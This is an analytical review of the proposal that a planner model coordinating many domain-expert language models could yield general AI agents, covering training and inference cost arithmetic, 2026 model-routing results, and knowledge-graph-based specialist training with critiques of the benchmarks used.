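# Planner models directing domain-expert language models: whether this leads to general AI agents

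## What the proposal is and what it has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though researchers do not agree on an exact definition. One proposal for reaching it is to train many language models, each an expert in a single domain, and add a planner model that divides each task among them and combines their results. The main alternative is to keep improving single general models, which may call copies of themselves for help. Some products already divide work among agents. IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough* describes Perplexity Computer, which breaks a job into pieces and gives each to a separate agent, with the agents running at the same time.

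### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A generalist is a language model trained on broad data and intended for any task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with worked answers. It changes the weights, so its effect lasts through every later use. A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model. It does not change the weights and affects the model only while the model is processing it.

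A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Past that limit the model loses earlier instructions, and Eugene Vinitsky of New York University told IBM that performance degrades as the input grows, even within the limit. This is one reason to use several agents on a long task, since each has its own context window.

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes into the context window for the model's next step. An agent is a model that repeats this process in a loop, often for many rounds. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the control loop, is called the harness. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a position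 paper from Princeton University, borrows a comparison from a survey of agents in which the language model is the engine and the agent is the vehicle around it. The same model can perform quite differently in another harness, so a fair comparison between two models has to use the same harness for both.

### Specialists, role agents, planners and routers

Suppose a battery maker asks a team whether to license another company's patent on an electrolyte additive. The question needs a chemist, a patent lawyer and a financial analyst, and none of them can answer it alone. The patent covers the additive at concentrations of 2 to 5 percent, and the chemist finds that it lengthens battery life at 3 percent. The lawyer notices that 1.5 percent might fall outside the patent, so the chemist now has to find out whether the additive still works at that concentration. If it does, the company may need no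 license. If it works less well, the analyst has to weigh a shorter battery life against the royalty. If the royalty is high, the chemist might look for a substitute, and the lawyer would then have to check the patents on that.

A developer can supply the chemist as either a specialist or a role agent. A specialist is a model trained or tuned for one domain, perhaps on chemistry papers and worked problems. A role agent is a generalist model prompted to act as an experienced battery chemist. It may have tools such as a chemistry database, but the developer doesn't change its weights. A role agent may do the job well because a generalist learns a good deal of chemistry in its ordinary training, but its success would not be evidence for training separate experts.

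Writers on the subject use the word "specialized" both for models trained in a domain and for agents assigned a role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common roles such as researcher, coder, tester and critic, and characterizes each by its main capability and typical tools (the critic has none). The sub-agents in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) are "specialized" by their access to tools like web search or code execution. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) gives HuggingGPT and MetaGPT as examples of a single pattern, though only HuggingGPT has specialist models, which ChatGPT directs. In MetaGPT, a language model acting as project manager coordinates others in roles such as engineer and architect. Writers also use evidence about one kind to support claims about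 the other. Belova and colleagues, who argue for trained specialists, cite MetaGPT's roles as an example in the passage where they claim that specialists together outperform a single massive model.

The planner is the model that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Many papers call it an orchestrator or a supervisor. In a simple system, it is a generalist with a longer prompt. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that this prompt gives the rules for distributing tasks and the format in which the other agents must answer. A worker is any model or agent that receives part of the task from the planner, whether it is a specialist, a role agent or a plain generalist.

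A router does less than a planner, since it sends a whole query to one model without dividing it. Belova and colleagues describe both operations. In their design, a medical model routes a question about diabetes straight to a diabetes model. A question that involves both legal liability and an engineering failure needs planning, so the front-end model splits it between a legal model and a structural engineering model. Routing alone would not help the battery maker much, because any one specialist would lack two of the three kinds of expertise needed.

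In a handover, one agent passes instructions or results to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a common hub-and-spoke layout in which the planner delegates to the workers and collects their results, and the workers generally do not see the full task. In that layout, the chemist would learn of the 1.5 percent question only if the planner noticed its importance in the lawyer's report and passed it on.

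### The proposal in its proponents' words

Several proponents trace the idea to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explained intelligence as the interaction of many small and simple parts. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, developed a detailed version for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing stock of services that are each good at a bounded task, including some that coordinate others. A task that no existing service covers goes to a service that develops new ones, which takes longer and costs more. Drexler argued that once the stock is broad, extensible and well integrated, it is general artificial intelligence, with no need for a single general agent.

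Drexler's argument rests on how knowledge is structured. Human organizations outdo individuals because their members learn different things in parallel, which works because many blocks of specialized knowledge, such as organic chemistry and financial management, "have little mutual dependence". Answering the battery question requires both, and there the dependence is strong. Drexler's partial answer is that managing work across fields overlaps only a little with the knowledge inside each field, so a separate coordinator can do it. That is plausible for running a chemical plant, but less obviously true when the decision depends on a detail like a concentration range, which a coordinator who knows neither the chemistry nor the law would not understand.

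The 2019 report came out before GPT-2, and in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) concedes that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become, and that training models on everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful". In his revised scheme, large models are the planners. They keep track of context and do the high-level reasoning, while smaller models, which he expects to be far cheaper to train and run, supply expertise in each domain. Generality becomes "a specialized role — coordinating rather than containing all capabilities". He attributes the limited results so far to obstacles other than computing. The people who could curate training data for a cardiology model work in hospitals, and AI companies have found it easier to scale up general models. His leading example is Biomni, a biomedical system in which a language model directs 150 specialized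 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain trained models, but Biomni is closer to one generalist model with many tools than to a team of expert language models.

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, call their version "expert orchestration" and build it on the thousands of models that already exist. "Judge" models score these on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality, and a router uses the scores to choose a model for each query or part of a query. They compare relying on one model for everything to making a general practitioner perform brain surgery. They acknowledge that many specialists will be derived from general foundation models, and they count this in the scheme's favor because it extracts more value from those models, but it also means the scheme depends on someone continuing to build them.

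Belova and colleagues at Princeton make the most ambitious proposal. They envisage "societies" of small models, each with superhuman depth in one domain, gained from curated data and structured knowledge such as knowledge graphs (networks of facts that link one entity to another). The specialists may consult each other directly, and the planner is a small model too. By adding domains, they write, developers can "asymptotically approach AGI". They then suggest that if such a society outperformed human experts in every domain, nobody would need a single general intelligence. Two of the open questions they list are central: whether a planner can assign work accurately without general intelligence of its own, and how to settle a dispute when, for example, a medical model and a legal model reach conflicting conclusions. Drexler avoids the first difficulty by making the planner a large generalist,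 but his proposal then depends on progress in the rival approach of building large general models.

Some proponents also make a mathematical argument. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learner can do perfectly on every conceivable task, and then derive advantages for systems of several agents over a single learner. The theorem by itself favors neither side, because a team with a planner is also one system that maps tasks to answers and is limited in the same way. A general agent also only has to be competent across human tasks, which is much easier than being perfect on all conceivable ones.

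Drexler and Quirke and colleagues also point to "mixture of experts", a design inside many large language models, as a parallel, but the resemblance is mostly in the name. The experts in that design are small sub-networks within the layers of one network, and a gating component activates a few of them for each piece of text. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of these experts, which all had the same architecture and came to specialize in narrow features of syntax and meaning during training. None specialized in a field such as chemistry or law, and none could answer a question by itself. The design shows that a network can grow much larger with little extra computation per word, but it provides no evidence about separately trained models that exchange instructions and results.

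### The case for single general models

The best-known statement of the rival view is a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks that learn their own. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps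 at first but later holds back progress.

How far this counts against teams of specialists is debatable. Sutton criticized building in knowledge by hand, and a model that learns chemistry from data is an application of the learning he favors. The chess and Go programs he cites were also narrow systems, so their victories are evidence for general methods but don't settle whether one system should do everything. The lesson does apply to the parts of a team that people design, including the list of domains, the borders between them, and the knowledge graphs that Belova and colleagues make central to their training. A planner that learned how to divide the work itself would avoid most of this criticism.

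The record of language models is more direct evidence. Belova and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which a Microsoft Research team reported that GPT-4 performed close to the human level on many tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, without specialized training for them. Other researchers disputed the team's suggestion that this was an early form of AGI, but one model had shown this breadth. A generalist also has an advantage in the battery case because it can read the patent and the test results in the same context window, with no handover between models. If the work is too long for one window, the generalist can call copies of itself to work in parallel, which gains speed without specialists. Quirke and colleagues reject the objection that generalists with tools are good enough, arguing that specialists consistently outperform them in high-stakes or knowledge-intensive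 domains.

### Four claims to test

That reply is an empirical claim, one of four that must hold for the proposal to be a coherent path to a general agent.

1. Specialists beat generalists at equal cost. The cost has to include training as well as use, and the generalist should have the same tools. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defends something weaker, that small models are "sufficiently powerful" and more economical for many of the calls agents make. A cheap model can be adequate for a repetitive subtask without being more expert than a generalist.

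2. A planner can divide and assign work well. If it divides the task badly, the fault reaches every worker. A planner that sent the battery maker's three questions out separately and stapled the replies together could receive three correct reports and still recommend a license the company does not need.

3. The team's gains exceed its coordination losses. Some of the loss is coordination overhead, meaning the extra turns, tokens or time that a team uses compared with a single agent on the same task, and some is information that drops out at handovers. The yardstick is the single-agent baseline, the score of one agent on the same task with the same tools. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which complementary specialists exceed any solo member, yet reports that productive coordination among real agents remains difficult.

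4. The whole can handle tasks nobody planned for. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of experts would be genuine general intelligence, but what the collection deserves to be called is a separate matter from what it can do. Suppose the battery decision turned out to hinge on export controls, and the team had no specialist in trade law. The planner would have to recognize the gap and find a way to fill it.

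Each of these claims can fail separately. If planning and coordination work but specialists are no better than generalists, the best team is a group of generalists, which amounts to the rival course with helpers added. If everything works except on unforeseen tasks, the result is a useful product for known kinds of work but not a general agent. Experiments with role agents can inform the claims about planning and coordination, because dividing a task and passing on results raise many of the same difficulties however the workers were trained. They cannot show that specialists beat generalists, because every worker in them is a generalist.

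## Why many small experts might cost less than one large model

A developer pays once to train a language model and again each time someone uses it, which is called inference. Proponents of expert teams expect savings on both. Drexler uses a short calculation to argue that training would cost less.

### Training cost and the square of size

The size of a model is its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights. Every token of training text passes through the network, and the computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Larger models also need more text. With a fixed budget, developers get the best results by increasing text and parameters in proportion, because a large network that sees too little text wastes much of its capacity. With N for the parameters and D for the training tokens:

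- cost is proportional to N × D
- D is proportional to N
- so cost is proportional to N²

A model one-tenth the size trains on a tenth of the text and uses a tenth of the computation on each token, so training it takes a hundredth of the computation. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler concludes that the computation for one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the 100 models would have ten times as many parameters as the single model, and the 10,000 would have 100 times as many. Small models also use less computation for each word they generate, so he expects them to produce 10 to 100 times more output per dollar.

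The rule that training text should grow with model size gives the best model for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model for longer because it will be cheap to run. If they trained every model on the same amount of text, training cost would grow only in proportion to model size. The budget would then buy ten models of 50 billion parameters or 100 of 5 billion, with no more parameters in total than the original large model.

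### What the arithmetic leaves out

Drexler's team of models needs far more training text than the single model. Each 50-billion-parameter model trains on a tenth as many tokens, but there are 100 of them, so together they train on ten times as many. For the 10,000 smaller models, the total is 100 times as many. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for a 5-billion-parameter specialist. For a specialist in battery chemistry, that is about 10 million scientific papers of 7,500 words each, far more than researchers have written on the subject. Most of its training text would have to be general, and the other 9,999 models would train on much the same general text.

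This repetition uses up capacity. Suppose that grammar, arithmetic, common sense and the ability to follow instructions take 4 billion parameters in any model. A 50-billion-parameter specialist then has 46 billion left for its domain, so 100 of them hold about nine times as much as the single large model. A 5-billion-parameter specialist has 1 billion left, so 10,000 of them hold about 20 times as much as the large model, despite having 100 times its parameters. The real size of this common core is uncertain, but it takes up the largest share of the smallest models.

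Developers can fine-tune copies of an existing model so that each expert doesn't have to relearn the core. Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA write in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that this takes only a few GPU-hours for a small model (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models). Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which Belcak and colleagues cite as examples of capable small models, learned from text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

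Distillation requires a large teacher model, so the comparison should include that model's cost. If the teacher costs as much as Drexler's 500-billion-parameter model, it uses up the whole budget before the first specialist exists. His planner is also a large generalist. Companies are building such models anyway and can spread the expense over many uses, so specialists may still be a cheap addition. But if the team depends on a large generalist, the square law no longer shows that the team costs less to create than a generalist.

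Each of the thousands of domains also needs its own data. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning a small model on one task, or 100 million to 1 billion examples for 10,000 specialists. Drexler acknowledges that his figures cover only computing, but he expects AI assistants to guide experts through selecting the data and designing the evaluations. His evidence that companies are already adopting teams of models on a large scale is weak. It comes from one AI model's summary of another's research report, with a warning not to cite the figures as facts.

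### Small models for routine calls

The argument for cheaper inference does not depend on training thousands of experts. Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They consider such models easier to operate than large ones, and both adequate and cheaper for most calls. By their figures, serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion.

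The main argument for small experts is that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. Developers write long instructions to make a general model do one task, such as turning a customer's message into a database query, and the surrounding software accepts the answer only in an exact format. A small model trained on that one format should make fewer formatting mistakes. Such models specialize in a recurring operation, such as extracting data or summarizing one type of document, rather than in a field like chemistry or law.

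Belcak and colleagues propose a procedure for replacing the large model in an existing agent:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model and its tools, except those that converse with the user.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential information.
3. Group similar requests automatically to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose candidate small models for each task by ability, license and memory requirements.
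5. Fine-tune them on the examples, perhaps by distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain the small models and the router from time to time on new data.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that suitable small models could reliably handle about 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT (a team of agents with assigned roles), 40 percent in Open Operator (which automates workflows) and 70 percent in Cradle (which operates computer programs through their screens). They based these estimates on reading how the agents work and did not test them by replacing the models. In MetaGPT, they expect small models to manage routine code but to need more training data for architectural reasoning and debugging.

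Much of the evidence offered that small models are good enough comes from general-purpose models. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, has 2.7 billion parameters and matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and coding while running about 15 times faster. This supports using a smaller model, but it doesn't show that the model needs to be specialized.

One of the three objections Belcak and colleagues answer is that a large model will always understand language better than a small model of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that studies of scale hold the architecture constant and leave out fine-tuning, and that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer. They add that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding helps little. This last reply assumes that a planner has already divided the work well, so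 some of the difficulty moves to the planner. Longer reasoning also uses up part of the money saved by choosing a small model.

The second objection is that specialist models may leave hardware idle. A provider can use a generalist for requests of every kind, but a specialist in patent law may go unused for most of the day. If the specialist's chips are busy 5 percent of the time and the generalist's 50 percent, that difference raises the specialist's relative hardware cost per answer tenfold, which would cancel the low end of the claimed saving. Belcak and colleagues accept the objection as valid and write that "the jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling software and falling setup costs to help. Fine-tuned specialists that share one base model could also share chips. The third objection is that large models have a head start in investment and engineering, which Belcak and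 colleagues concede could prove decisive.

A low price per call is also misleading if many calls fail. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, propose dividing total cost by the number of successful tasks. They claim that small models usually reduce this figure by a factor of 10 to 30. But they count a task as successful when the output has the right format and the tool runs without an error, so a correctly formatted wrong answer would pass. Their results table contains only examples for readers to replace with their own measurements, so it is not evidence for the claim.

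### The energy argument

Belova and colleagues argue that energy use will force the industry toward small specialists. They write that inference can account for more than 90 percent of the energy a heavily used model consumes over its lifetime. If so, eliminating training energy entirely would save less than 10 percent, and the energy used per query matters much more than Drexler's square law.

Belova and colleagues mainly compare a query to GPT-4o, which uses about 0.42 watt-hours, with a complex query to DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 33. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it generates a long text of intermediate steps before it answers. Both models are large generalists, so the roughly 80-fold gap reflects how much text they generate and how hard the query is. A specialist that reasons at length would also use much more energy. Belova and colleagues expect structured knowledge to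 reduce the need for long reasoning, but the comparison does not test this.

They also write that a query on a phone consumes only milliwatts, but elsewhere they give 4 to 7 watts for an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone, about a thousand times more. They report a speed of 14.9 tokens per second for a model of that size. At those rates, a 200-token answer would use about 0.02 watt-hours, not counting the energy needed to read the prompt. That is about one-twentieth of what the GPT-4o query uses. If the phone's model first generated 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it would use about 0.4 to 0.7 watt-hours, as much as the GPT-4o query or more.

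The most dramatic figure in their paper is an estimate of 11 billion kilowatt-hours for training an OpenAI model code-named Orion, more than a large nuclear reactor produces in a year. The estimate divides $1 billion of computing expenditure by an electricity price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which assumes that OpenAI spent all the money on electricity. As a rough check, a chip that rents for $2 an hour and draws a kilowatt, including cooling, uses 9 cents of electricity an hour, or about 5 percent of the rent. If electricity was the same share of Orion's computing expenditure, the estimate falls to about half a billion kilowatt-hours.

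Newer hardware weakens the case further, since it makes large models more efficient too. Belova and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use 25 to 50 times less energy per token than the previous generation on some workloads. They also concede that cheaper inference may increase use so much that total energy consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

### A worked cost example

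As an illustration, suppose a team of models completes a task using the same number of tokens as a large generalist working alone. A large planner handles 30 percent of the tokens at the generalist's price, and small workers handle the other 70 percent at a tenth of that price. The team then costs 30 + 7 = 37 percent as much as the generalist.

Teams usually need extra tokens because the planner writes instructions, the workers read them, and the planner then reads the results. If the team uses three times as many tokens as the single model, split between planner and workers in the same proportions, it costs 3 × 37 = 111 percent of what the single model costs, so it is no longer cheaper. In general, the team's cost as a fraction of the single model's is m × (h + (1 − h) × r), where m is the team's token count divided by the single model's, h is the large model's share of the team's tokens,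 and r is the workers' price per token divided by the large model's.

| Large model's share of tokens | Workers' relative price | Tokens used | Cost against one large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1× | 37% |
| 30% | 10% | 3× | 111% |
| 10% | 10% | 3× | 57% |
| 30% | 30% | 1× | 51% |
| 30% | 30% | 3× | 153% |

If the planner handles 30 percent of the tokens and the workers cost a tenth as much per token, the team breaks even when it uses about 2.7 times as many tokens as the single large model. Even free workers would leave 30 percent of the original cost, so keeping the planner's share small matters more than finding cheaper workers. NVIDIA states that multi-agent systems build up token histories 15 times as long as those of standard chat. An agent working alone also uses far more tokens than a chat, so that figure can't be used in the formula. A later section reports measurements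 against one agent on the same task.

### Savings measured in 2026

In August 2026, NVIDIA released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source router that chooses a model for each step of an agent's work but does not plan the work. NVIDIA describes several methods for making this choice. In one, a cheap model starts the work while another model checks its progress at every turn and hands the session to a stronger model if problems persist. Another method looks at recent tool use, and chooses the stronger model after severe errors and the cheaper one for steady editing after tests have passed. A third trains a small network to predict how likely each available model is to succeed.

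According to NVIDIA, its internal benchmarks show that Switchyard matches the accuracy of the best models while reducing the cost of a task to nearly one-third of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Futurum Group's *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* reads NVIDIA's chart somewhat differently. Opus alone cost about $180, adding one cheap NVIDIA model reduced this to about $95, and adding two more open models reduced it to about $72, or 40 percent of the original. The first cheap model accounts for nearly four-fifths of the saving. This suggests that two well-chosen models capture most of the benefit, which is discouraging for a plan that involves thousands. Futurum also points out that no cost-conscious team would use Opus for every step.

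Two of NVIDIA's partners have published more detailed results. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran 145 tasks, including customer support and incident investigation, five times each. NVIDIA reports that routing between its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model and Opus 4.8 sent 7 percent of calls to Opus and cost 74 percent less than using Opus alone, but was about 6 percentage points less accurate. Cognition, which makes coding agents, routed between Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper Kimi K2.7. This solved 50.6 percent of a set of coding tasks, 2.8 percentage points less than Opus 5 alone, at an average of $3.11 per attempted task, about 28 percent less. The cost per solved task was about 24 percent lower, not counting the expense of finding and repairing the additional failures.

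Routing adds expense and delay. In LangChain's test, the judge accounted for up to 21.2 percent of the total cost, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. The total varied between $2.16 and $3.61, depending on when the router called the stronger model, which makes budgeting harder. LangChain estimated the added delay at about 700 milliseconds and advised against using the software for short or time-sensitive work. Shivam writes in *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* that a small model may fail several times before the router switches models, and the extra calls can erase the saving.

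NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these results. TechRadar notes that routing work to small open models encourages companies to run them on their own hardware, which NVIDIA sells. Shivam points out that the headline figure comes from internal benchmarks, not an independent audit. The tests by NVIDIA's partners, LangChain and Cognition, are more informative because they report a loss of accuracy, but both companies are integrating Switchyard into their products. None of the three results comes from a team of domain specialists directed by a planner. The savings come from sending easier steps to cheaper models, at least one of which, Kimi K2.7, is a generalist.

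### What cheaper general models do to the argument

A specialist's lower price is an advantage over a large model only if no generalist is already as cheap. Belova and colleagues list output prices of $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $2.19 for DeepSeek-R1. Both are generalists, and their prices differ by a factor of more than 11, as large a difference as in the worked example. Their example of inexpensive training, DeepSeek-V3, is also a generalist, and the computing for its training cost $5.5 million. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. As Drexler notes, this design reduces cost only by a constant factor and leaves the square law in place, but for DeepSeek-V3 that factor is about 18 (671 divided by 37), comparable to the inference savings that Belcak and colleagues expect from small models.

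A company can also save money by switching its single agent to a cheaper model. NVIDIA reports that, in another test with LangChain, its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra matched the highest-scoring closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the inference cost per run. LangChain adjusted the harness without anyone retraining the model. This is again a vendor's claim, but the system tested used neither a router nor specialist models.

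If the price of large generalists falls by two-thirds and the price of small workers stays the same, the workers in the worked example cost 30 percent as much as the large model instead of 10 percent. The team's cost rises from 37 to 51 percent of the single model's, so the team saves money only if it uses less than about twice as many tokens as the single model. Small models may become cheaper too, which would preserve the gap. But a small generalist would benefit from the same price cut as a specialist of the same size, without the cost of domain data and separate training, so the specialist is worth the extra cost only if it gives sufficiently better answers in its domain.

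## How a domain-expert model is made and when it beats a general one

Most domain-expert models are general models that developers have trained further in one domain. Researchers have mostly tested them without a planner or other worker models, so the results are evidence of how well they answer on their own, not of how well they work in a team.

### Ways to make a specialist

The most expensive method is to train a new model from scratch on domain text. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did this in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model. Its training corpus held 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, so nearly half of it was not specific to finance.

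Continued pretraining avoids that repetition by taking a finished generalist and resuming its original training, next-token prediction, on text from the domain. The legal model SaulLM-54B (2024) is the generalist Mixtral trained further on about 540 billion tokens of legal text. Training on the new text can overwrite older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning uses worked examples instead of raw text, and developers often do it with adapters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, each large matrix of weights W stays frozen. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 164,000 numbers, or 0.6 percent as many. Training therefore requires far fewer computing resources,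 but the small matrices also limit how much it can change the base model.

The worked examples often come from distillation and include the larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs no such text. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The program must be able to check the answers, for example by testing whether a proposed molecule has the required formula. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, an attempt counts as good if it scores above the average for attempts at the same task. Developers usually combine several of these methods.

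### The Princeton recipe

Belova and colleagues, from the Princeton group that proposed "societies" of small experts, argue that good domain text gives a small model recall and fluency but not the ability to combine facts in long chains. They therefore generate the training examples from a knowledge graph. Each fact in the graph is a triple, such as "aspirin, may treat, heart attack", and a path of connected triples gives a chain of reasoning. Each step along a path is called a hop. For example, diabetes can cause kidney disease, which can cause anemia, so the path from diabetes through kidney disease to anemia has two hops.

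Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, applied the method to medicine:

1. They started with a graph of diseases and drugs built from the Unified Medical Language System, a reference work that medical experts curate.
2. A program picked a starting point, favoring entries it had seldom used, and took one to three random steps.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each path into a short patient case with a multiple-choice question.
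4. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the path as well as the question, wrote out the reasoning.
5. Two models checked each item, and the team kept only those that both approved.
6. The team fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open generalist trained for reasoning, on 24,000 of these items. Each training run took about 20 hours on eight GPUs.

The team built ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions across 15 categories of disease, to test the resulting model, QwQ-Med-3. It beat the open models by 10 to 20 percentage points. It also beat OpenAI's o3 and its own teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the path when it wrote the training examples but not when it answered the test questions.

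The specialist had several advantages in this comparison. The same process, graph and question-writing model produced both the training questions and the test. The team removed training items that shared a complete path with a test question, but allowed partial overlaps. QwQ-Med-3 could also answer each question up to 16 times and take a majority vote, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt per question.

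Tests from outside the graph show a much smaller effect. With voting for both models, QwQ-Med-3 and its base scored as follows:

| Test | QwQ-32B (base) | QwQ-Med-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing-exam questions) | 87.1% | 85.4% | −1.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 78.0% | 78.2% | +0.2 |
| MedMCQA (entrance-exam questions) | 71.6% | 73.3% | +1.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 91.6% | 92.9% | +1.3 |

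The average gain is about 0.4 percentage points. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these tests mostly measure recall, whereas ICD-Bench requires a chain of inferences. That may be true, but a large gain that appears only on a test built from the training graph could also come from learning that graph's associations and question style.

In a follow-up, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. They fine-tuned it on 19,660 questions and then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. The reward was 0.1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1.5 for mentioning the entities on the question's path in the reasoning. Accuracy on ICD-Bench was 83.6 percent with both stages, against 76.0 percent with fine-tuning alone. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning without fine-tuning did not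 consistently beat fine-tuning.

Under Kansal and Jha's reward, a wrong answer that mentions every entity on the path earns 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions none earns only 0.1. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) applies the method to neuroscience and corrects this flaw by giving the bonus for following the path only if the answer is correct. It also shows that the method doesn't need a graph that experts have already built. Language models extracted about 8,000 triples from a single textbook, two other models rejected 1,843 of them, and another program expanded the rest to 19,755.

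Kansal and Jha report that their model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, especially on questions with long paths, where the two general models' accuracy stayed flat or fell. Their model did best on five-hop questions, answering 89.3 percent correctly, although it had trained on paths of no more than three hops. They interpret this as evidence that it learned to compose facts. But there are only 225 five-hop questions, and the model scored above its average on them, which suggests that they are not harder for it. A longer path may simply put more clues into the patient's case.

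The difficulty ratings have a similar problem. Dedhia and colleagues rated a question as hard if QwQ-32B usually got it wrong, so the base model scores near zero on the hardest questions by definition. Some questions may be hard because the official answer is doubtful. Kansal and Jha print one whose answer attributes a patient's low antibody levels partly to "complement hyperactivation" (an overactive part of the immune system), yet the case describes normal complement levels, which overactivity would usually lower. The phrase also appears in the name of a rare inherited disease that causes protein loss through the gut, so it may have come from the graph. A model trained on the same graph is more likely to accept such an answer than one that reasons from general medical knowledge.

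The latest version of the recipe tries to correct factual errors before reinforcement learning. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) built graphs for diabetes and gastroparesis (delayed emptying of the stomach) and attached related facts from the same passage to each triple. They then found the single facts that their model still got wrong, trained it further on those, and removed triples that looked faulty. Accuracy on single facts reached 100 percent, but only on the questions that remained after this process. The repaired models gained more from reinforcement learning than unrepaired ones did. This strengthens the case for the recipe as a training method, but the study compared only versions of one model, so it can't show that the recipe beats a current generalist.

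### Earlier contests between specialists and generalists

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared the two models using Bloomberg's published scores. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent and BloombergGPT 43 percent. In judging the sentiment of financial news, GPT-4 scored 86 and BloombergGPT 51. BloombergGPT was slightly better only at picking out the names of people, companies and places. Training on Bloomberg's archive didn't make up for the difference in general ability, but the financial data may still have helped, since GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power.

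Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 kept its lead longer. It scored 86.5 percent on MedQA in the spring of 2023, a record at the time. That November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2 percent for GPT-4 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Their method, Medprompt, did not change the model's weights. For each new question, it searched a set of practice questions for similar ones and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them earlier. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options in different orders, and Medprompt chose the most frequent answer. The method still needed medical practice questions, and the repeated answers made it more expensive, but a hospital could apply it to a newer general model without any training.

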